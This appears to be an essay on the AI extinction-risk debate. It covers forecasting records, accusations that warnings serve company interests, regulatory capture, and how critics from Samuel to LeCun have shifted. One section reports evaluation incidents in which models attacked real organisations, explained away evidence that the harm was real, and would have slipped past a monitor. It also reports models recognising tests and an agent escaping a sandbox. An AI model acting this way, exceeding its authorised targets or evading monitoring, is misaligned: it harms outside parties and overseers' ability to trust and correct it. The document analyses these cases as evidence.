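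Advocates have a better record of predicting how fast AI would advance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off. Leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast from March 2025, which readers had accused of repeating industry hype, was also too slow.

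People who were right about speed could still be wrong about danger, and most predictions of danger haven't come due yet. Coxon's five-year warning and the killings that *AI 2027* places in mid-2030 can't have failed by December 2026. A record of failed extinction predictions would be hard to interpret, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Scoring advocates' predictions about what comes before a catastrophe would be more useful, and some of those have come due.

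### The incidents of 2026

Much of the new evidence comes from AI companies themselves. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

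In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and added a fourth incident. It now thought that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about possible harm. The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers re-ran this episode from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

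The other models behaved differently. One research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real, but carried on in most re-runs. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between models, and no goals beyond the assigned task. A search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no other case as serious. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. However, Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning that any model would behave this badly. One type of monitor would have missed the incident because it would have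 classified the target as simulated based on the model's written reasoning.

### How each side reads them

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, did not share the autumn's alarm. In October he told Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the public debate was a "clown show" and that it was "complete and absolute nonsense" to think AI would come alive, realise people were exploiting it and decide to wipe them out. He does see real risks in cybersecurity and product liability. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and worries more about AI agents.

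Kaplan's worries cover incidents like Anthropic's, in which a company tested a product without isolating it properly and strangers suffered. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But Kaplan rejects a story about a machine that comes alive and resents people, and the advocates' argument requires neither. Mythos 5 did its damage while trying to finish an exercise. An account based on liability also leaves open why the model explained away so much evidence that the damage was real.

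Some advocates thought the danger was already close. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported on 10 September that Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of losing control catastrophically and irreversibly in the very near term. The incidents alone don't establish that. A model that attacks the wrong target in a test is far from being able to defeat every attempt to stop it, and none of the models in Anthropic's account was trying to escape human control.

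It is fairer to compare Anthropic's incidents with what each side had said beforehand. Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unwanted way to score well. The incidents fit that view fairly well, since the company had already seen milder forms of both faults and does not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment.

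The critics' faith in trial and error also has some support. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But Yudkowsky and Soares had warned that a model's good behaviour might reflect its training to appear friendly. That warning is harder to dismiss because Astra often recognises when it is being tested, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. Transformer also reported that the independent evaluator Apollo Research thought this made Apollo's own tests much less informative.

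Advocates had also long predicted that developers would lose the ability to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Transformer noted that Astra's reduced reliance on such reasoning came months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. That forecast was specific and right about the direction of change, though its date was too late, so it counts against the claim that advocates only ever explain events afterwards.

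### What would count against each side

Neither side can run the decisive experiment, which would be to build a system that could overpower people and see what it does. But both can state in advance how they expect weaker systems to behave.

| Observation | Counts against |
|---|---|
| As models improve, they misbehave less in real use as well as in tests | Advocates |
| Developers' tests accurately predict how often a new model will misbehave after release | Advocates |
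| Researchers give capable models chances to escape control that look real and likely to succeed, and the models refuse them | Advocates |
| Models pursue aims that nobody assigned, or cooperate to evade oversight | Critics |
| Developers train a fault away in tests, and it persists in real use | Critics |
| Faults become harder to detect or correct as models improve | Critics |

The third observation would weaken the advocates' case the most, because it would test a model in a situation where, according to their theory, resistance would benefit it. It is also the hardest to obtain, since the model must not suspect that it is being tested. The fourth would most weaken the case of critics who think that the models in the incidents so far were carelessly pursuing assigned work.

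Anthropic's incidents have created a smaller test of whether trial and error can fix such faults, and it could produce a result much sooner. Before releasing a model, the company now checks it for the biased reasoning and recklessness that Mythos 5 showed. If later models pass these checks and also behave well in real use, trial and error will have fixed a fault that the earlier tests missed. But later models might pass and still attack other people's systems, which would mean that Anthropic had improved the test results without fixing the fault.

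## The argument that the warnings serve their authors

Much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from the companies whose models caused them. Those companies sell AI, and several of their leaders say it could kill everyone. Many critics think the warnings are better evidence about the people who give them than about machines. They allege four motives: to advertise a product, to draw attention away from misconduct, to win rules that keep out rivals, and to satisfy something like a religious faith.

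### The four charges

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that many people who warn of extinction believe it, but says that alarm can become "a kind of salesmanship", because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. In October he went further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, arguing that the industry has long cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe the myth itself. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public, and writes that customers will assume an AI that can wipe out civilisation can also handle some emails.

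In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, says that talk of extinction diverts attention from corporate accountability by turning questions about it into abstract puzzles about control, and casts executives as humanity's reluctant guardians. Ball gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and got into the data platform Hugging Face. News reports said that it had "gone rogue", but Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The story of a rogue machine makes the company look better than a story about careless engineers would. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that such stories also draw attention away from data centres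 and AI weapons while executives get rich.

Trump's adviser David Sacks makes the third charge, that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the US airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. Safety rules can also protect established companies even if officials are honest. If complying costs $5 million a year, a startup with revenue of $20 million spends a quarter of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05 per cent. People on the left worry about this too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way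 to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen combined this charge with the religious one in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed a distinction between the Baptists who supported Prohibition out of conviction and the bootleggers who profited from it. In his view, some people who warn about AI are bootleggers, and the sincere ones belong to something like an apocalyptic cult. O'Sullivan compares early writing on superintelligence to medieval theology, intricate but disconnected from the AI that people were building. Salvaggio (2025) compares a conference on AGI to "a church service for someone else's faith" in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, though he thinks the people there are well-meaning experts, not frauds.

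These critics disagree about what the companies want. O'Sullivan thinks the story helps them get "minimal regulation", while Sacks thinks it helps them get a lot of regulation. Both could be right about different companies, but the same warning can't be strong evidence for both strategies.

### What each motive would lead us to expect

Each charge is partly a claim about facts, so we can ask what we would see if it explained the warnings.

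| Alleged motive | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| Advertising | People start to warn when they have something to sell, and stop when they no longer do |
| Diversion | Companies talk about future machines and keep quiet about their own failures |
| Shutting out rivals | Companies support laws that cost their rivals more than themselves |
| Quasi-religious belief | People outside the group are much less worried, and members ignore evidence |

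Alexander considered the first three charges in October 2026 and called them all "clearly false". He co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not neutral, but most of his evidence is about public events that others can look up.

### Who warned, and when

He begins with people who have no company to promote. AI Impacts' 2024 survey found widespread concern about extinction, and most of the researchers it surveyed were academics. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both began warning the public in 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

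This is good evidence that people worry about AI without being paid to. It doesn't quite establish Alexander's stronger claim, that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because he gives no comparable figures for company staff. He also says neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years and gave his warning as he left.

The idea is also older than the companies. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander answered the claim that fear of AI came from Silicon Valley. He traced the idea to Bostrom, at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and noted that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before technology tycoons did. O'Sullivan's own history of the idea goes back further, to the mathematician John von Neumann.

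Several company heads also gave their warnings early. Dario Amodei debated AI safety strategy with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped the organisations building AI could be made to cooperate on safety. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, kept asking how the plan would help them raise money and win. Sam Altman wrote in a blog post in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI announced its founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

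So Amodei and Altman did not invent the danger to promote companies they already had. But their early warnings don't refute Serazio's claim that a warning can be part of the sales pitch whether or not the speaker intends it. People who believed AI would be immensely powerful were the most likely to start AI companies, and investors had reason to prefer founders who believed it. The richest companies could therefore end up with leaders who sincerely hold the most profitable beliefs. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour describes part of this process. He doesn't doubt the good faith of those giving the warnings, and says fear of AI helped justify founding OpenAI, on the reasoning that conscientious people had to build AI before someone worse did. He calls the result "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both draws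 on hype and adds to it.

The companies' paid advertising fits the charge less well. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials offered help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. Companies also pitch to investors, and Maréchal (2026) writes in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that a major part of SpaceX's June pitch depended on the claim that AGI or superintelligence was close. That pitch relied on the machine's power and promised benefits, which a company can advertise without mentioning extinction. Anthropic's reputation for safety is probably a better example of warnings helping a company commercially. O'Sullivan says the company raised billions by presenting itself as the careful alternative, an image that would be worth much less if customers thought AI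 was harmless.

### People who resign

Alexander names several employees who kept warning about AI after they left their companies. If they had warned only to raise the value of their shares, they should have lost interest. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later gave even odds of doom soon after AI reaches the human level. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. The New Statesman (2026) reported that another safety expert at Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, resigned in February with a warning that "the world is in peril".

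Giving up that much money is strong evidence of sincerity, but weaker evidence that insiders generally share the fear. People who resign in alarm make the news, while those who have stopped worrying and leave for a better salary do not. A fairer test would be to survey everyone who left a leading company in a given year. Some who leave go on to run organisations that depend on public concern about AI, which gives them a new stake, though usually a much smaller one than they gave up.

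### What companies admit and what they lobby for

The charge of diversion fits companies' language better than their disclosures. Ball found that a report on the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had commissioned from an outside agency, made the software agents sound like staff by calling them "recruiters" and "coordinators". The linguist Brigitte Nerlich complained that the report did not treat the corporation as a responsible party with norms and ethics of its own. The criticism is fair, but a company that wanted people to look only at the distant future would have little reason to publish its own failures, as Anthropic did when it reported that its models had attacked real organisations.

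Lobbying is a better test of the capture charge, and there the companies have behaved differently. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. The following month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately pressed European officials to weaken their AI law, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom later vetoed. OpenAI has praised regulation in general and resisted particular laws, which fits O'Sullivan's account much better than Sacks's.

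Anthropic fits Sacks's account better. It told Newsom that the benefits of the 2024 bill probably outweighed the costs, and it endorsed a milder California law a year later. But the 2024 bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the later law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Few startups would have had to comply, so both measures were poorly suited to shutting them out.

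Sacks has a stronger case against a federal bill that he says Anthropic wrote. In October 2026, he objected that it treated any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a frontier model (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training at that threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Many startups can raise that much, and the cost falls as chips improve. Sacks said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Congress could largely meet his objection by raising the threshold or adding a revenue test. If Anthropic fought such a change, that would be good evidence for his charge.

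If Anthropic is trying to capture the government, it isn't doing well. It has quarrelled with the Trump administration over ethical limits on military use of its models, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that its proposed rules have been poorly received elsewhere. Jack Clark, a co-founder, called Sacks's accusation "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. This lack of success is only suggestive evidence against the accusation, because Anthropic could have tried to capture the government and failed.

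Regulation may also help large companies when nobody intends it to. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. If so, lawmakers should worry about these effects even if everyone who gave a warning was sincere.

### The antitrust suit

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). This is a good question for any one company, but part of the answer for several companies together came within a week.

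Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him that day. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the rivals had agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that paying customers therefore get less for their money.

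The suit gives some support to people who distrust the companies. Antitrust law exists because competitors who agree to compete less usually say they have a good reason. But Amodei had acknowledged the legal problem in his essay and asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover safety talks, which someone organising a secret cartel would be unlikely to publish. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. The court will have to decide whether a series of public statements amounts to an agreement, which it can do without deciding whether AI is dangerous. The plaintiffs don't deny that it is. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, distrusts the companies' motives, but he also said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

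### Whether the belief is a faith

People outside the movement share the worry, as the survey of mostly academic researchers shows, so membership can't be the only source of the worry. Advocates also revise their forecasts, as Carlsmith and the AI Futures Project did. In making his case against the movement in October 2025, Salvaggio described AI as "hopelessly stupid" and thought there was only flimsy evidence of progress towards AGI. Advocates' forecasts of what AI would soon be able to do have since turned out better than his doubts, though their forecast of extinction remains untested.

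Salvaggio also noticed that in policy discussions, people who raised doubts about AGI apologised for sounding like sceptics and insisted that they weren't. Advocates should take this seriously, because if doubters feel they have to do that, some will keep quiet, and agreement in the room will reflect less independent judgement than it seems to.

### When a speaker's motive matters

A motive matters when we have to take someone's word. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and a witness would warn of it 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. The warning should then raise the listener's estimate to 50 per cent. If the witness profits from alarm and would warn 60 per cent of the time even when there was no danger, the estimate should rise only to about 14 per cent. If the witness would warn equally often in either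 case, the estimate should stay at 10 per cent, so a motive can make a warning worthless but can't make it evidence of safety.

Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for some things. They can't repeat its search for other serious incidents, so they have to ask whether it would have published a worse result. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and Ball is right to ask how he reached that number.

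An author's motives don't matter when people can check the argument for themselves. Anyone can train an agent to collect coins and see whether it learns the wrong goal. The same is true of critics' arguments. Seymour, for instance, says that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and that a "goal" is only an engineer's name for a regular output, so it can't produce further goals such as self-preservation. Jacobin is a socialist magazine with an obvious dislike of technology companies, but that has no bearing on his argument. The problem with his argument is that a chess program doesn't want anything either, yet it defends its queen because losing the queen makes defeat more likely.

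### Critics who have a stake

Many critics of the risk argument would also profit if people believed them. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes Sacks as both a venture capitalist and a White House official. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, Jensen Huang's company sells AI chips, and LeCun has his own company.

In 2018 Seth Baum, who had earlier counted the world's AGI projects, distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose. His main example was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s claimed that scientists hadn't settled whether smoking caused cancer, to keep governments from regulating cigarettes. Fossil fuel companies later did much the same with global warming. Baum thought AI companies could copy them, especially since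 the experts on the danger would often be the people building the machines. He compared relying on those experts to leaving research on smoking and cancer to the agronomists who grow tobacco.

Baum found only hints that people had begun to use scepticism as a political tool. Some academics played down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation, perhaps because exaggerated promises had led to funding cuts in the 1970s. Executives such as Eric Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg had dismissed the danger while their companies had reason to avoid regulation. But only two of the 45 AGI projects dismissed the danger, and sceptics weren't paying for advertising campaigns. Baum also recognised that a company might express concern to look responsible, much as polluters advertise that they care about nature.

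Far more money is involved now. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on electing politicians who oppose strict AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, so each side can now point to the money behind the other.

Alexander's tests for advocates give a similar result when applied to critics. Ball, O'Sullivan and Gebru doubt the danger, but they don't own AI companies and they want more regulation of AI, so investors' interests can't explain all scepticism. Sacks was giving an opinion when he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and listeners should give it less weight because of his interests, as they would with Amodei's opinions. They can judge his objection to the federal bill's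 threshold without considering his interests, because anyone can do the arithmetic.

Baum also worried that other people could make dishonest use of honest sceptics' doubts. Ball wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and the theft of artists' work, but a lobbyist who wants no laws at all can still quote him on extinction.

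## How critics' positions have moved since 1960

In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that machines that learn could act faster than people could understand or correct them. Arthur Samuel replied in the same journal that September. Samuel worked for IBM, which sold computers, and had written the program that Wiener used as his main example.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, objected to a common belief that a machine can give back only what people have put into it. People inferred from this that they could change its course whenever they liked. Wiener pointed to IBM's draughts program, which used its past games to adjust the weight it gave each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat its programmer, so Wiener thought the programmer no longer fully controlled it.

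Norbert Wiener accepted that people could probably work out why a machine behaves as it does, but he feared they would do so too late. A driver who reacts slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work, and an off switch helps only if someone knows when to press it. In his examples, machines could do harm without being hostile. A bottle factory told to produce as much as possible could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win by the rules of those games but destroy the country, if the rules left out something the country cared about. He wanted people to be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really desired.

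### Samuel's answer

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of Samuel's reply to Wiener. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will", and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think human will is an illusion. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, the press had presented Wiener as a better-educated version of Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who imagined machines taking over, so Samuel was also responding to this coverage.

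Samuel conceded a good deal by allowing that a machine could have "subsidiary intentions" derived from its programmer's. One of these could be to resist being switched off, which is all that instrumental convergence requires.

Four years later Samuel explained his confidence to the magazine *Fortune* (Burck 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*). He expected programs to rewrite their own rules, program other machines and design more powerful ones. But he argued that somebody would first have to show a machine how to do these things, which would require people to understand the task even better than before, and so they would stay in control. He allowed one possible exception, an artificial brain as complex as a human one, but guessed that the chance of building it was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

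Samuel was wrong that people must understand a skill before a machine can acquire it. Developers now train models to do things that nobody knows how to write down as rules, and some of the models' abilities surprise them. Samuel's account of his program also supports Wiener's argument more than Samuel intended. He said the program beat him only because it could do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years, but an overseer who needs years to check a few seconds of work can't correct it in time.

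In 1981 Samuel returned to the dispute in comments on a paper that Wiener had written in 1952. Wiener had then thought computers were so much simpler than brains that the only danger lay in people's own stupidity. Samuel (1981) wrote that computers had become far more complex and that the gap was no longer so marked, "but the conclusion is still valid". Samuel thought the new chips would have greatly increased Wiener's later fears, which he called "almost paranoid", but they did not increase his own.

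Between them, Samuel's three statements contain early versions of several objections that critics still use.

| Samuel's argument | Later version |
|---|---|
| A machine has no will (1960) | Intelligence brings no desire for power |
| Its intentions are the programmer's (1960) | AI is a tool, and the danger is the people who use it |
| People must understand a skill before they can give it to a machine (1964) | Engineers will learn to control AI as they improve it |
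| An independent artificial brain is wildly unlikely (1964) | Superintelligence is too far off to worry about |
| Critics of the computer blame it for human failings (1981) | The real fault is carelessness |
| Belief in the danger is magical (1960) or nearly paranoid (1981) | The warnings come from a kind of faith |

He did not argue that the warnings distracted people from present harms, that they applied only to future generations, or that Wiener, a university professor, was using them to advertise a product.

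### Five critics since 2015

The next table gives dated statements by five prominent critics. Some statements, such as a complaint about other people's motives, do not contradict any step of the risk argument.

| Critic and date | Claim | Step denied |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, September 2019 | Intelligence brings no wish to dominate | AI would resist correction |
| LeCun, June 2023 | An existential threat is "preposterously ridiculous" | None in particular |
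| LeCun, February 2026 | Superintelligence may not come in his lifetime | Developers will soon build very capable AI |
| LeCun, 1 October 2026 | Rogue agents did what people had asked, and better containment would have stopped them | AI may pursue unintended goals; it could succeed |
| LeCun, 12 October 2026 | AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and improves too gradually for a sudden takeover | Developers will soon build very capable AI; it could succeed |
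| Andrew Ng, February 2015 | The danger is like overpopulation on Mars | Developers will soon build very capable AI; work done now helps |
| Ng, October 2023 | Large technology companies spread fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI | None |
| Ng, December 2023 | GPT-4 would not kill people even when he tried to make it | AI may pursue unintended goals |
| Oren Etzioni, September 2016 | Superintelligence is beyond the foreseeable horizon | Developers will soon build very capable AI |
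| Etzioni, February 2020 | Warning signs will leave ample time to prepare | It could succeed; work is needed now |
| Etzioni, June 2023 | "Hypothetical" is too polite a word for talk of existential risk | None in particular |
| Gary Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Developers will soon build very capable AI |
| Marcus, March 2023 | Unreliable AI in wide use is a nearer danger than superintelligence | Developers will soon build very capable AI |
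| Marcus, September 2026 | Machines will presumably become superintelligent, but they aren't trying to take over, and nobody has shown how they would kill everyone | AI would resist correction, for now; it could succeed |
| Eric Schmidt, 2016 | People would turn the computers off | It could succeed |
| Schmidt, May 2023 | AI poses an existential risk, through cyberattacks and biology | None |
| Schmidt, December 2024 | When a system can improve itself, people should think seriously about unplugging it | None |
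| Schmidt, March 2025 | Rival states should deter one another from racing to superintelligence | None |

The statements by Ng, Etzioni and Schmidt end before 2026, so they can't show how that year's events affected the three men.

### Four kinds of move

Critics may change their minds because of evidence, keep their conclusion but give a different reason for it, narrow their claim, or adopt the opposing view. Some do more than one of these at once.

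The best-known convert is Geoffrey Hinton, who changed sides in response to evidence. According to the New Statesman, he had long believed that machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence, which has benefited from millions of years of evolution. In 2023 he told an audience in Cambridge that a few months earlier "I suddenly changed my mind". Fortune (2023) reported that he had revised his view of how well the systems he had spent his life studying could reason. He changed sides because of how capable he thought AI would become, so someone who had rejected the risk argument for a different reason could have seen the same evidence without changing their mind.

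Schmidt has also changed sides, though he has said less publicly about why. In 2016 he thought people would simply turn a dangerous computer off. At a *Wall Street Journal* event in May 2023 he called his concern about AI "existential", but the dangers he described involved people misusing it. In December 2024 he told ABC News that someone should be ready to unplug AI systems once they could improve themselves. He had assumed in 2016 that people would use this remedy, and was now urging them to prepare for it. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. It discusses loss of control directly and proposes that states threaten to sabotage any rival project that tries to seize a dangerous lead.

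Etzioni has kept his conclusion that existential risk is no reason for alarm, but his reasons have changed. In 2016 he relied on a poll about when superintelligence would arrive. In a February 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review* he relied on warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. They included self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that could formulate their own learning problems. He wrote that if one of these signs appeared, people would still have ample time to design off switches before human-level AI arrived.

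This improved on the poll because he said in advance what should change people's minds. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and AI does part of the work of AI research, so at least one of his canaries, and perhaps two, has collapsed. By his test, people should now be designing the off switches. He could still say there is plenty of time to do it, but he gave little evidence for that forecast.

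Ng's reasons have changed as well. In 2023, VentureBeat described him and LeCun as believing that worries about existential risk were overblown, or even a conspiracy theory that large companies were using to consolidate power. That December, Ng described a small experiment in his newsletter, *The Batch*, in which he gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans were the main cause of them. He tried many different wordings, but the model never called the function and instead proposed things like a publicity campaign about climate change.

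The experiment is weak evidence about later systems, for the same reason that good behaviour by a weak controller at the dam would be. It is still a better kind of reason than suspicion of the companies, because anyone can repeat the experiment with a newer model. Ng may also have believed all along that AI would be easy to train to behave, and mentioned the date in 2015 because an interviewer had asked about the future, so his newer reason didn't necessarily replace the older one.

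LeCun is harder to classify, because he uses several arguments at once and has used some of them for years. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the argument about dominance, which Pinker also uses, in *Scientific American*. Taylor's *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (2023) quotes him as calling an existential threat ridiculous. When he was asked at a summit in India in February 2026 whether superintelligence would arrive soon, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).

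That autumn LeCun had to explain why AI agents had broken into real companies. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test software. He called the incidents totally preventable and said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". He is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented the break-ins, but nobody had asked the agents to attack outside companies.

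LeCun has also changed what he says about the companies' motives. In 2023 he and Ng suspected that big firms gained from the fear. In 2026 he told Forlini that warnings from Amodei and Altman were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both views can be true if fear drives away customers but wins favourable laws, though they count against the common claim that the warnings are advertising. His opinion of Amodei has stayed the same. While LeCun was still at Meta, The Decoder quoted him calling Amodei "deluded" about the dangers and power of current AI, and he used the same word in October 2026.

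On 12 October LeCun narrowed one of his claims. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reported that he told a meeting in Seoul that AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He was responding honestly to what AI had done that year, but the exception is large. AI research consists mostly of those two subjects, and a system that is original in both could help to build a successor that is original elsewhere. LeCun thinks the successor will need a different design, one that learns to predict how the physical world behaves, and he has founded a company, AMI Labs, to work on it. If he is right, the need for a new design would delay the danger he denies, but the new design might also create that danger.

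Marcus's position has moved less than it appears to in the table. He said in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, and in 2026 that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually. These statements are compatible, because the first criticised one method and he never claimed that no method could work. He also repeated a complaint he had made a year earlier in the *Times Literary Supplement*, that nobody explains how a machine would kill everyone. He limits his claim about motives, writing that machines are not trying to take over "at least not at present nor anytime soon". This makes the claim easier to test, because a single clear attempt would refute it.

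### When an unchanged conclusion is suspect

A critic can be right to answer new evidence with a new reason for dismissing the risk. Assigning a probability to each step toward catastrophe helps show when such a change is suspicious. Suppose a critic thinks a catastrophe requires three independent events: developers build a sufficiently capable system, the system has badly wrong goals, and it defeats every attempt to stop it.

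| | System exists | Badly wrong goals | Defeats control | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Progress makes the system likely | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9% |
| The same, with strong evidence that goals are easy to get right | 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.2 | 1% |

If events raise the chance of the system existing from 10 to 90 per cent, the critic's estimate should rise from 1 to 9 per cent. It can stay at 1 per cent only if the other two estimates, multiplied together, fall to a ninth of their earlier value. In the last row, the chance of badly wrong goals has fallen from 50 per cent to under 6. That might be justified, but the critic has to give the evidence for it. If the critic says only that the danger still seems remote, the 1 per cent probably never came from the three estimates.

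The reason should also be strong enough to justify the size of the change. Ng's experiment with GPT-4 might persuade someone to lower the middle figure a little, but it could hardly support a ninefold cut, because both optimists and pessimists would have expected GPT-4 to refuse.

Not every critic has to revise so much. If someone thought from the start that a machine had only a 0.0002 chance of defeating human control, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.001 per cent to 0.009 per cent, which is nine times higher but still tiny. That critic could watch AI improve very quickly and remain calm without being inconsistent. Critics who relied mainly on when such a machine would arrive, as Ng and Etzioni did in 2015 and 2016, need to explain their position when the expected date changes.

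In 1964 Samuel dismissed the idea of an independent artificial brain, largely because he thought the human brain was too complex to imitate. By 1981 he was writing about million-fold gains in speed and size, and he expected computers to take over many tasks that people had thought only humans could do. This change did not affect his other argument, that a machine has no will. It should still have raised his estimate of the chance he had compared to a nationwide heart attack, but he did not give a new one.

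### Who counts as a critic

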